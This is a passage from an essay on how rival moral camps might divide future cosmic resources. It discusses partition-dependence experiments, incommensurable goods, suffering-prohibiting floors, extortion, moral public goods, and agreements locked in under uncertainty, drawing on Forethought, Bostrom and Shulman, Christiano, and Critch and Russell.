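A share is safe from this kind of manipulation if it depends on a quantity whose total stays the same when a group divides. If shares go to people, a camp of thirty that splits into two camps of fifteen still has thirty shares. If they follow credence, 30% credence in utilitarianism can become 15% in each of two versions. The planner then has to choose what to measure. Counting people raises the problems of copied minds, and measuring credence raises the question of whether probabilities should work like property. Either choice is better than counting camps, because it gives a reason for each camp's size. But neither implies that camps should get equal shares just because there are several of them.

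### Experiments on splitting

People often divide things by counting categories, so the result depends on how the options are grouped. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) call this *partition dependence* in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. In one of their experiments, participants divided a hypothetical donation between one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% on average when all five appeared in a single list, and 55% when the same four local funds appeared under one heading. These averages are close to the 20% and 50% that an equal split between the listed categories would give.

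In another experiment, graduate students advised a university on how to distribute financial aid by family income. One group saw five income brackets up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where financial aid had been heatedly debated. The researchers thought strong opinions might weaken the effect, but the figures were 94.7% and 49.4%. They then showed 98 other people both sets of brackets side by side and assigned each person one set by the last digit of their student number. Participants could see that the brackets were arbitrary, yet they still gave 93.0%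 and 51.7%.

An even split across brackets would have given families below $75,000 five sixths of the aid with the first set of brackets and one sixth with the second. The actual gap between the groups was about two thirds as large, and in both groups poorer families got more. So people had views about need, but the grouping pulled them towards an even split, and nobody could have worked out those views from either set of answers alone.

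Other replications suggest that the effect is real but varies in size. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the original experiments with 607 Americans online. The groups differed by 2.12 standard deviations in the financial aid experiment, compared with 3.54 in the original, and by 0.43 in a second experiment, compared with 1.34. Fox and colleagues had found that experience weakened the effect, but Li did not. Xing and colleagues report that three attempts to reproduce an experiment with sweets in divided bowls found no effect, so grouping doesn't influence every kind of choice.

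Savers may behave similarly when they invest for retirement. Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2007) describe the "1/n heuristic", in which someone offered n funds puts an equal amount in each. With one stock fund and one bond fund, such a saver holds half her money in stocks. If her employer adds another stock fund, that share rises to two thirds, although she has no new reason to take more risk.

Setting shares by credence may not solve the problem in practice, because the way options are grouped can also affect the probabilities people assign to them. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, describes a 2025 study that again found this effect, called partition dependence, in several tests of probability judgment, though it was weaker than in the original research. A planner who sees five versions of utilitarianism listed beside one version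 of humanism may become more confident in utilitarianism than she would with a shorter list.

Splitting is not necessarily a mistake. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) found that people also split donations for reasons they could defend. Each participant could keep $100 or give some or all of it to charity, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Participants could give to their favourite charity and to a deworming charity that experts considered about 100 times as effective as typical charities.

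When participants had to give all the money to one charity, only 17.7% chose the effective charity. When they could also divide the money equally, 51.6% did so, 45.6% gave everything to their favourite, and 2.7% gave everything to the effective charity. The average amount that the effective charity received rose by 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51. Another group could choose any proportions, and their median split was 75% to their favourite and 25% to the effective charity. So although about half of the participants chose a 50/50 split when it was the only split on offer, it would have been a mistake to infer donors' weights from that choice.

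A love of variety can't fully explain these results. When Caviola and Greene offered three pairs of charities, each including the participant's favourite, 56% chose the pair that added an effective charity, 21% the pair that added a popular one and 22% the pair that added one with no special description. Diminishing returns were part of the explanation. Raising the favourite's share of a split donation from 10% to 40% made 15% more participants willing to split, but raising it from 60% to 90% made only 5% more willing.

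These donors seem to have weighed two things they cared about, one of which they could largely satisfy with part of the money. That fits the critic's picture quite well. But donors who chose the split also rated it the fairest option, and those who rated it fairer found it more appealing, even after accounting for how effective and personally meaningful they thought it was. They apparently both weighed the goods and liked even treatment.

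Experiments in which Americans divide $100 or a hypothetical aid budget are only a rough guide to how a civilisation would divide galaxies, and future planners would have more time and better advice. The experiments still give a reason to distrust the feeling that a particular split is obviously fair. Before relying on that feeling, a planner could divide the camps in several ways and check whether the same shares still seem right.

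### Goods that nobody can compare

The critic assumes that a planner who chooses between goods must regard them as having some definite relative importance. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied this in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, arguing that people's ultimate ends are many, that they can conflict, and that no single standard ranks them in every case. Someone who gives up some liberty for the sake of equality has lost something that the extra equality doesn't replace. The choice may be reasonable, but it doesn't show that the two goods had a definite relative importance before she made it.

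Being unable to rank two goods is different from giving them equal weight. Suppose a planner can't decide whether a galaxy devoted to knowledge is better than one devoted to beauty. If she thought them exactly equal, a slight improvement to the knowledge galaxy should make her prefer it. If she still can't decide after the improvement, she didn't think them equal. The two goods are *incommensurable* for her, at least in this comparison.

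One way to represent this is to give her a range of weights instead of one. Suppose she thinks a human utopia could reasonably count for anything between a tenth as much and ten times as much as a universe of bliss. By the formula above, every humanist share from about 0.1% to 1% is best at some weight in that range, and she can choose any of them without error. But even very rough comparisons rule out most splits, so she should still reject 0.01% as too little and 20% as too much.

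The planner still has to use weighted sums when the camps themselves are undecided. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to individuals who each have a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The planner then forms a weighted sum for each combination of the individuals' utility functions, and in one version of the theorem she can't ignore any combination.

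Suppose instead that the goods are completely incommensurable, so that no weighting is better than any other. Then the planner makes no mistake whether she gives the humanists 0.32%, nothing, or everything. This removes the critic's objection to the split, but also any objection to a universe of pure hedonium. A pluralist who wants to rule out the hedonium needs a further claim, such as that losing a good altogether is worse than having less of it. That claim already compares the goods to some extent, because it implies that the last of the beauty matters more than a little extra pleasure.

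Berlin thought people could still reason about choices between incommensurable goods. He recommended compromises that keep people out of desperate situations, and he expected the right balance to vary with circumstances. For the galaxies, this might mean the camps first agree to prevent the creation of miserable minds, then divide the rest within broad limits. This approach would not justify a precise figure such as 0.01%.

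### Respect for people and respect for their goods

A mother who leaves her two daughters equal amounts is being fair to two people. If she divided the money equally between a hospital and an opera house instead, it would be much harder to say whom she was being fair to. Medicine and opera have no claims of their own, so an equal split between them needs a reason based on what each is worth. A split between rival camps can likewise rest on respect for the people in them or on respect for what those people value.

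The philosopher John Rawls distinguished a *modus vivendi*, which is an agreement of convenience, from an *overlapping consensus*, in which each party supports the arrangement for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. Ord mentions this distinction when he discusses a utilitarian and a Hindu who promote vegetarianism together for very different reasons. It also applies to the grounds for accepting a split. If hedonists let scholars have half the galaxies because they would lose more by fighting a war, the two groups have a modus vivendi. If each group believes that people who disagree are entitled to equal shares, they have an overlapping consensus.

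Even in an overlapping consensus, the hedonists respect the scholars as people with their own lives and convictions. Respect for knowledge itself would be a third reason for the split, and could apply even if there were no scholars.

Three changes in circumstances show how these reasons differ. In the first, the scholars lose the power to fight. In the second, they all become hedonists. In the third, they lose interest in knowledge and devote themselves to counting blades of grass, a standard philosophical example of a pointless desire. The table shows what each reason would then imply for the half of the galaxies that went to knowledge.

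| Reason for the split | Scholars lose their power | Scholars become hedonists | Scholars turn to counting grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the peace | No reason to continue | Pleasure gets it | Grass counting gets it |
| Fairness to the scholars | Knowledge keeps it | Pleasure gets it | Grass counting gets it |
| The value of knowledge | Knowledge keeps it | Knowledge keeps it | Knowledge keeps it |

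The critic's argument applies fully only to the last row. Someone who reserves galaxies for knowledge, whatever anyone wants, has to explain why it should get half and not a tenth, which requires comparing knowledge with pleasure, even if only roughly. Someone who acts out of fairness has to compare people's claims instead. Equal shares are a plausible answer for people but not for goods, because we have less freedom to choose what counts as one person than what counts as one good, at least until people can be copied.

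A pluralist may object to a split based on fairness to people, because it protects knowledge only while somebody wants it and would support counting grass just as much if somebody wanted that. A good with no supporters would get nothing. If beauty mattered but no one cared about it, an agreement that was perfectly fair to everyone could leave the universe ugly.

The shares that Lloyd's proposal gives to moral views are harder to defend on grounds of fairness. His imaginary owners have entitlements, but a view isn't a person, so a planner doesn't wrong utilitarianism by giving it nothing. If she controls all the galaxies and nobody else has a claim to them, she has no one to be fair to. Her reason to set some aside for knowledge must then be that knowledge may be valuable. To decide how much, she has to compare how valuable it might be with the value of other uses of the same galaxies.

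## What happens when one share affects another

The example of the three camps assumed that each camp was indifferent to what the others did with their shares, but real camps would often care a great deal. To a utilitarian, creating miserable minds is just as bad when another camp does it with its own share, a billion light years away. Camps can also benefit from what the others do with their shares if they want some of the same things to exist. So how good a division is for a camp depends on how the other shares are used as well as on the size of its own.

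### Suffering in another camp's territory

If scholars fill a galaxy in their own share with libraries, a hedonist may regard it as a waste, but by her standard it is no worse than leaving the galaxy empty. She would be worse off by that standard if the scholars caused suffering, because she considers suffering worse than an empty galaxy.

Suppose the utilitarians and the knowledge camp each hold half of all resources. The knowledge camp uses 1% of its half to study history by simulating past wars and famines, and the simulated people are conscious. If the utilitarians think a unit of resources spent on this misery does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on bliss does good, their score falls from 0.5 to 0, the same as for an empty universe. If they think it does 1,000 times as much harm, they score −4.5. At that ratio, even if they held 90% of all resources, they would score −0.1 if the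 knowledge camp spent 1% of its 10% on the simulations.

The camps could give each other *full autonomy*, so that each does as it likes in its own territory. Or they could agree on a *common floor*, a short list of prohibitions that apply everywhere. In Forethought's proposal for space, the AI on every probe would enforce a code like this.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that even a very weak guarantee of personal choice can conflict with the Pareto principle when people have preferences about each other's private affairs. People often defend such guarantees by pointing to what majorities would otherwise do. In Sen's example, someone wants pink walls when most people would rather see white ones, and a liberal society should let her have them whatever the majority prefers.

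Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells Amartya Sen's example of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the novel and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that only Prude read it. Similarly, two camps that leave each other alone can end up with a result that both consider worse than some alternative.

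Lewd and Prude could make a deal, and so could the utilitarians and the knowledge camp. Even if the resources used for the simulations had no other use, the knowledge camp would lose only 1% of its value by stopping them. The utilitarians could compensate it with 0.5% of all resources. If they think misery counts 100 times as much as bliss, this deal would raise their score from 0 to 0.495. Under a common floor, the knowledge camp would have to stop the simulations without compensation.

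The simulations end in both cases, but under full autonomy this depends on someone with resources caring enough to give some up to stop them. Such deals also give camps a reason to plan more cruelty. So for suffering, a floor seems clearly better than autonomy if someone can enforce it and keep the list short.

### Enforcing a floor

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that society needs to be able to enforce rules on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private machines. Otherwise, an owner could create, imprison and mistreat minds without anyone noticing. They propose something like child protection services. An AI might also abuse conscious beings it creates within its own mind, which they call "mind crime", so some rules may have to cover private thought.

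Such inspections would be intolerable if human officials did them, but Bostrom and Shulman think digital inspectors could protect privacy better. An inspector could examine everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, every camp could check how it worked. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

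It is harder to decide what the floor forbids. A rule that protects only those who object to being harmed would be too weak, because designers could build minds that consent to misery. Bostrom and Shulman therefore recommend against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. They would still allow contented digital actors to play characters who suffer, and programs without consciousness to imitate suffering. Under these rules, the knowledge camp could keep much of its history.

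Some camps would lose more from a ban on suffering. For example, a camp might want its planets to have real wilderness, where animals starve and eat each other, and replacing those animals with unconscious imitations might ruin what it values. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that limited harms to digital characters might be acceptable where similar treatment of humans or animals would be, but the camps may disagree about what treatment of humans or animals is acceptable. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply published online, objects that parts of Bostrom and Shulman's list are too conservative and too closely modelled on human beings, as if one could adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to fit digital minds.

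### When the majority bans what a minority values most

A system that can stop torture in every computer can also stop any other activity in them. Bostrom and Shulman mention that minimum wage laws, gambling laws and drug prohibitions might apply inside computers once most people live there. Forethought warns that under majority rule, people could ban activities they don't especially value but a minority values highly.

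Suppose 90 people find hedonium slightly distasteful and 10 people want nothing else. Each person owns 1% of all resources. Each of the 90 would give up at most 0.01% of her own share to be rid of hedonium, or 0.009% of all resources in total. The hedonists hold 10% of all resources, and a ban would make all of it worthless to them. The majority would not give up enough to compensate the hedonists for a ban, but it would win a vote by 90 to 10, even if a ban required a four-fifths majority.

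Requiring supporters of a ban to compensate those who lose by it would help. But utilitarians would then have to compensate torturers for stopping, which the floor was meant to avoid. One could instead forbid only acts that have a victim, such as torture, and allow those that are merely distasteful, such as painting walls pink.

The camps may still disagree about who is a victim. A preference theorist might say that designers badly wrong a mind if they fill it with bliss but leave it unable to want anything, while a hedonist would say that nobody has ever been better off. Setting any floor means taking a side in some disputes like this, so no floor can be wholly neutral between values.

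A reasonable way to compare prohibitions is by how much of a camp's ideal each would destroy. A ban on miserable minds would barely affect most camps, because few ideals require misery, while a ban on hedonium would destroy the hedonists' whole ideal. This comparison doesn't settle every case, since a ban on miserable minds would also destroy the whole ideal of a camp of sadists. But it suggests that a prohibition this destructive to a camp needs a much stronger justification than the discomfort of distant observers.

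Voters may not apply such a test. They lose nothing by forbidding something in a galaxy they will never visit, and Forethought notes that democratic incentives can lead people to vote to show loyalty to a social group. A floor that later majorities can easily extend is therefore dangerous to small camps, but a fixed one would leave out any abuse its founders failed to imagine.

### Threats

A camp that cares about what happens everywhere is also open to extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value at all.

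Both parties to an ordinary trade think it leaves the world no worse. But if Alice threatens Bob, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whatever he does. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well and may encourage others to threaten him. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show she meant it.

Compromise can fail even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to use extortion, in which case they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous groups.

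Threats that people do carry out can destroy far more value than their cost suggests. Suppose they use up 1% of all resources and everything else goes to good ends. What this does to the value of the future depends on how a moral view combines goods with bads:

- If the view subtracts bads from goods and counts them equally, the balance is 0.98. A view with a ceiling on value could still come very close to it.
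- If the view counts each unit of bads as much as 200 units of goods, the balance is −1.01, so the future is worse than an empty universe.
- If the view has separate limits for goods and bads, 1% of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million galaxies of bads, which may be more than enough to reach the lower limit. If the two limits are equally far from zero, the goods and bads cancel out.

Forethought uses distinctions like these to judge whether trade and compromise would produce a mostly great future. The table gives its conclusions for each view, assuming that view is correct. A view is *bounded* if it implies that value has a ceiling, and the unbounded views here are linear.

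| If the correct view is | With a small but meaningful share of resources going to executed threats | With such threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads weighed jointly with goods and not much more heavily | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads weighed jointly with goods but much more heavily | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Bounded, bads weighed separately, with a lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Within reach |
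| Bounded, bads weighed separately, with no lower limit or a much more distant one | Unlikely, and the total is probably negative | Within reach |
| Unbounded, bads not weighed heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views can share resources with it unusually well | Still doubtful |
| Unbounded, bads weighed heavily | Unlikely | Still doubtful |

These are qualitative judgements, and Forethought is highly uncertain about which type of view is correct. It also says it has not studied threats in depth. There is very little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

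Much depends on how large a "small but meaningful" share is, which nobody has estimated. It might be tiny, since people who make threats usually hope not to carry them out. But even a tiny share may be enough on a view that weighs bads separately. The second column therefore seems a reasonable warning for such views, but a less reliable one for views that weigh goods and bads together.

Preventing threats improves the outlook for every bounded view, and Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent them even if that requires large sacrifices. A common floor would help, because a camp that can't create suffering can't credibly threaten to create it. Full autonomy would make such threats more credible, because the camp would have a right to carry them out in its own territory. But a floor only prevents threats to do what it forbids. If it forbids only torture, someone could still extort resources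 from a camp that wants pristine space by threatening to build there.

Forethought doubts that every camp would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Camps that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could discourage hardball tactics that leave everyone worse off, but they are less sure how much it could help rivals reach an agreement.

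### Ten owners with a shared aim

People can also neglect things they all want because each decides how to spend her own share. Suppose ten people each own one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on her own private use at 1 and doesn't care about anyone else's private use. They share an aim, such as preserving knowledge, and each values a unit spent on it at 0.2, whoever spends it.

An owner who contributes alone loses 1 and gains 0.2, so she spends her unit privately. The others do the same, and each scores 1. If all ten contribute, each loses 1 but gains 2, so each scores 2. So the separate shares aren't Pareto efficient, even though every owner makes the best use of her own.

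| Other owners who contribute | Her score if she contributes | Her score if she keeps her unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

She always does 0.8 better by keeping her unit, so the owners can't rely on goodwill. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It usually concerns things people use, such as street lighting, but here the owners want the result to exist whether or not anyone uses it.

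Such aims get their name from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), which describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares a million times as much about her own welfare as about any one peasant's, so giving away a dollar is worth a cent to her. But if all the nobles are taxed equally, the peasants get $1,000 for every dollar she pays, which is worth $10 to her.

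Christiano says the nobles would therefore prefer a 90% tax, shared out equally, to no tax. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as he assumes, and nobles ignore one another's welfare, they would prefer it only very slightly, and would do best with a tax of about 45%. That fits his more cautious conclusion that the argument supports redistribution at rates such as 30%, 50% or 70%, but not making everyone equal.

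Forethought traces the idea, which is older than its name, to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman observed that someone distressed by poverty benefits equally no matter who relieves it, so people might be willing to give only if everyone else did.

### From ten owners to ten billion

In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor of Forethought apply the argument to distant galaxies. Suppose a million people own one each. An owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself ("self-sims") or with "consensium", whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares. She values a galaxy of self-sims 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium. But if everyone switches to consensium, she gives up one galaxy of self-sims for a million of consensium, and the future becomes 1,000 times better by her own standard.

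A second model adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g,

where x is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is her spending on self-sims, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. The table shows how people would spend $100 trillion.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
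| 10 billion people who act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who act together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on self-sims always adds 0.025 to the buyer's utility. A dollar spent on basics adds less and less, and reaches 0.025 once someone has spent $400. Nobody acting alone would buy consensium, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10^−12. But if 10 billion people each spend a dollar on it, each person gains 0.05, twice what a dollar of self-sims adds. Each person then spends only $100 on basics and the rest on consensium. By this formula, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

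The result changes abruptly with the number of participants. Each person values self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium, so if only 4 billion people joined the agreement, a matched dollar would add 0.02 and they would buy no consensium. Forethought guesses that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. At the lower ratios, a much smaller group could fund a shared aim.

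Above the threshold, how altruistic people are hardly matters. In the ten-owner example, they should all contribute everything whether they value a unit of the shared aim at 0.2 or 0.9. What they agree to fund then matters much more than how strongly they care about it.

### Ways to pay for shared aims

Forethought's preferred remedy is to spread power widely but keep a government that can tax everyone to fund shared aims they vote for. Spreading power increases the number of contributors, and taxation stops people from free-riding. Forethought therefore warns against dividing the future among millions of independent communities with no way to make anyone contribute.

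Social norms might also lead people to contribute, either to win praise or to avoid disapproval. Forethought expects such norms to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, which are too small to include everyone who shares an aim.

Contracts seem more promising, since everyone would gain from the right one. The ten owners could sign an *assurance contract*, under which each pays only if enough others sign. If the contract requires all ten signatures, each owner knows nothing will happen without hers, so signing gives her 2 instead of 1. But one stubborn or confused owner could block it. If the contract requires only eight signatures, that problem is smaller, but each owner may hope that eight others will sign so that she doesn't have to pay.

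Forethought models a contract that takes effect when 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as self-sims, it succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much, it succeeds 99% of the time. If those 100 million people value it only 0.001% as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001%, even though each signatory would get $900 of benefit per dollar paid if the contract succeeded.

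A small payment to signatories when a contract fails makes signing safer, but doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. Matching donations would attract contributors, but someone has to provide the matching money. Advanced technology could worsen the problem by letting people change their own values. Someone who expects to be offered a contract could stop caring about the shared aim so that nobody would ask her for money. If everyone did this, nobody would fund the aim. The essay covers repeated contracts less thoroughly, so its pessimistic conclusion about voluntary schemes is provisional.

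Forethought also considers *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which assumes that the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains many distant agents who make decisions much as we do. If I fund consensium, that is evidence that they will too, although I can't influence them. Agents who reason this way have no incentive to free-ride, because keeping their own money is evidence that the others will keep theirs. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund shared aims. But the proposal depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the agents' decisions match. The essay's three authors disagree about how large the benefit would be.

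### Objections to funding shared aims

The argument works best if people value both private and shared goods linearly, and Forethought admits that people's preferences might take another form. People today rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is more effective than they had thought. If people set aside a fixed fraction of their money for moral aims, cooperation would make those aims cheaper but wouldn't increase what anyone spends on them.

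With diminishing returns, dividing power equally could reduce funding for a shared aim unless the owners have some way to act together. Suppose each person values private spending x and total shared spending g at √x + √g. By the essay's formulas, a dictator would put 50% of all resources into the shared aim. Ten equal owners acting separately would put in only 9%, because each still has private wants that the dictator would already have satisfied. If the ten coordinated, they would put in 91%.

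Readers of Christiano's post question whether people care about shared outcomes as he assumes. One suggests that altruism is unevenly spread, so real societies may not resemble his hypothetical kingdom, where everyone would support a tax but nobody would give alone. Another argues that people give mainly to be seen as good, since otherwise governments would cooperate on foreign aid as they do on pollution or arms control. This reader later withdrew part of the claim after remembering the World Bank and learning of the international target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Existing aid is weak evidence for either side, because Christiano's theory also predicts that people will give too little.

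A shared aim can also be worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature reserves in space as aims that people might fund when private consumption would be better. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Cooperation could also make a large group easier to threaten with something that all its members dread. That would be especially bad for people who mainly want to prevent terrible outcomes.

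People also won't necessarily put resources toward the aim that most of them share. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If she joins a billion fellow nationalists, each unit she gives is worth 10 million to her. If she joins all 10 billion people, it is worth only 1 million, so she will choose the smaller group. Similarly, a coalition of humans might use its resources for human-like minds even if other minds could flourish more with the same resources.

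Taxation brings back the dangers of majority rule. If three of the ten owners don't care about the shared aim, taxing everyone lowers their scores from 1 to 0 while raising the other seven from 1 to 2. Exempting the three would be fairer. The seven would still score 1.4 each, and nobody would do worse than before. Christiano says he would be happy to exempt purely selfish people from paying for redistribution, but points out that you can't just ask people whether they want to pay more tax. Any one of the seven could raise her score from 1.4 to 2.2 by pretending not to care, and if two of them did so, the other five would gain nothing by contributing.

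## Agreeing on shares early, and keeping to the agreement

A camp that controls every galaxy has little to gain by sharing them, even with a camp that would be satisfied with very little. It might have promised a share earlier, when it could still have ended up with nothing. So some divisions are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power.

### Before anyone has won

Suppose the utilitarians and humanists face a winner-take-all contest that each has an even chance of winning. Each side's expected value is 0.5 by its own standard. If they agree in advance to the 99.99/0.01 split described earlier, the utilitarians get a value of 0.9999 and the humanists about 0.91, whoever wins.

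After the contest, only the loser would still want this agreement. Winning utilitarians could raise their score from 0.9999 to 1 by keeping everything, and winning humanists could raise theirs from 0.91 to 1.

The divisions that both camps prefer to the contest depend on the odds. If the humanists have a probability q of winning, they should accept any share above roughly cq/(1 − q), where c is 0.00001 as before. The utilitarians should accept any division that gives the humanists a share below q.

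| Humanists' chance of winning | Smallest share the humanists would accept | Largest humanist share the utilitarians would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00001% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

Even humanists who are 99% sure of winning should settle for slightly more than 0.1% of the resources, since that gives them 99% of what they want. But if their chance of winning falls to zero, the utilitarians would offer them nothing.

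Two linear camps can't gain in this way. If the utilitarian and knowledge camps have even chances, each expects 0.5 from the contest and gets 0.5 from an even split. At any other odds, their expected scores still add up to 1, so a split that is better than the contest for one is worse for the other. Both could gain only if the contest wasted resources. If fighting destroyed a tenth of all resources, each camp would expect 0.45 at even chances, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than that.

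### Deals that depend on uncertainty

A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a contract made before lightning strikes the house, but not from one made afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the same is true of some agreements about the future. People would have to make them before or early in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. The paper covers deals about who gets the larger share of resources, how large the total is, and which moral view is correct.

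Its main example of a deal about shares is between the United States and China. In the example, each controls 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. Both value resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 to 100 units is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting the total evenly would give each about 5,000. Since 100 units each would match the value of the gamble, the deal has a surplus of about 9,800 units.

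The surplus is smaller when one side is ahead. It is 6,016 units at odds of 90/10 and 879 at 99/1. Suppose the odds are even today, and news tomorrow will make one side or the other a 90% favourite. If the two governments wait for the news, the surplus will fall by 3,784 units whichever side it favours. Forethought proves that in this model the expected surplus never grows with delay, whatever the starting odds. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger part of the surplus to sign now.

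This result depends on how the two governments value resources. If they valued them linearly, each would want about 5,000 units to give up the gamble, leaving no surplus. The result also requires them to roughly agree about the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand more than 6,300 of the 10,000 units.

A deal about the total works more like ordinary insurance. Suppose there is an even chance that private owners will be able to buy stars. If they can, two people will have 100 units each, and if not, 10 each. One values resources linearly, and the other, who is more cautious, values them by their logarithm. The cautious person agrees to give the linear one 30 units if the total is large, and to receive 8 if it is small. The linear person's average holding rises from 55 to 66. The cautious person will now have 70 or 18 units instead of 100 or 10, which is worth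 as much to her as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6. Deals like this would tend to give groups that value resources linearly more resources in the futures where there is most to divide.

People can also make bets that give them more resources in the possible worlds they care about most. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a totalist view is correct, on which the value of an outcome depends on its total well-being. If it is, each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben cares equally about resources either way, and both expect to have 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

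If Ava had many people to trade with, she could bet everything on totalism at fair odds and do about 9.2 times as much expected good as she would without any deals. The factor could not exceed 10, however high the stakes, because she would be moving her resources into a case with a one in ten chance.

Ava and Ben need an arbiter to decide which view is correct. Forethought suggests they choose an AI model that both trust, agree in advance on the wording of the question, and let the model cancel the deal if it can't reach a conclusion. An arbiter whose verdict had nothing to do with the truth would do Ava little harm. If it favoured totalism one time in ten, she would have 49.6 units on average. A biased arbiter could do more damage, because it would move resources towards the same views in every deal it judged.

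Whether people can make these private deals depends on how they come to own the galaxies. If governments hold auctions, as they do for radio frequencies, the parties can put money in escrow now and the winner can bid with it later. If everyone receives an equal claim, present wealth will be a tiny part of what people own, so they would have to stake future income, but common law courts generally won't enforce a sale of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If nobody can transfer their claims, people could trade only political influence, perhaps through vote swaps like those described earlier.

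### When the parties make different predictions

None of Forethought's deals requires people to disagree about the facts, but disagreement can create further gains. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

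No fixed weights can produce this policy. If a robot gave Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, it would give Alice the whole cake only if r were at least 2/3, and Bob the whole cake only if r were at most 1/3. The colour would not change either threshold.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agreement must instead let the weights change. The agent starts with a weight for each party and multiplies it by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has observed. It also uses each party's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.9 and his 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for an even split. When the parties have the same beliefs, every weight changes by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the result is Harsanyi's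 weighted sum.

Even camps that value resources linearly can gain from such bets. Suppose the utilitarian and knowledge camps are each 80% sure of opposite answers to a factual question. If they agree that whichever camp is right gets everything, each expects 80% of the resources on average, instead of the 50% it would get from an even split.

With a satiable camp, the shift can be much smaller. Suppose the utilitarians and humanists start with weights that would give the humanists 0.01%, and each camp is 90% sure of its own prediction. The humanists' share should rise to about 0.032% if they are right and fall to about 0.0027% if they are wrong. Given their own beliefs, the humanists' expected score rises from 0.91 to about 0.95, and the utilitarians also expect to give away less than before. The final division differs only because one camp made a better forecast, but someone who tried to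 infer the agent's values from it might think that human flourishing had become nine times as important, or a ninth as important.

Both camps expect to gain, but at least one of them is overconfident, and the total number of galaxies stays the same. The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Good advice from AI might remove many such disagreements. Where they persist, the weights can change greatly. If one camp's beliefs made each of ten observations twice as likely as the other's did, the ratio of their weights would change by a factor of 1,024. A treaty meant to guarantee every camp a share would therefore need to limit how much of that share a camp can lose through bad predictions.

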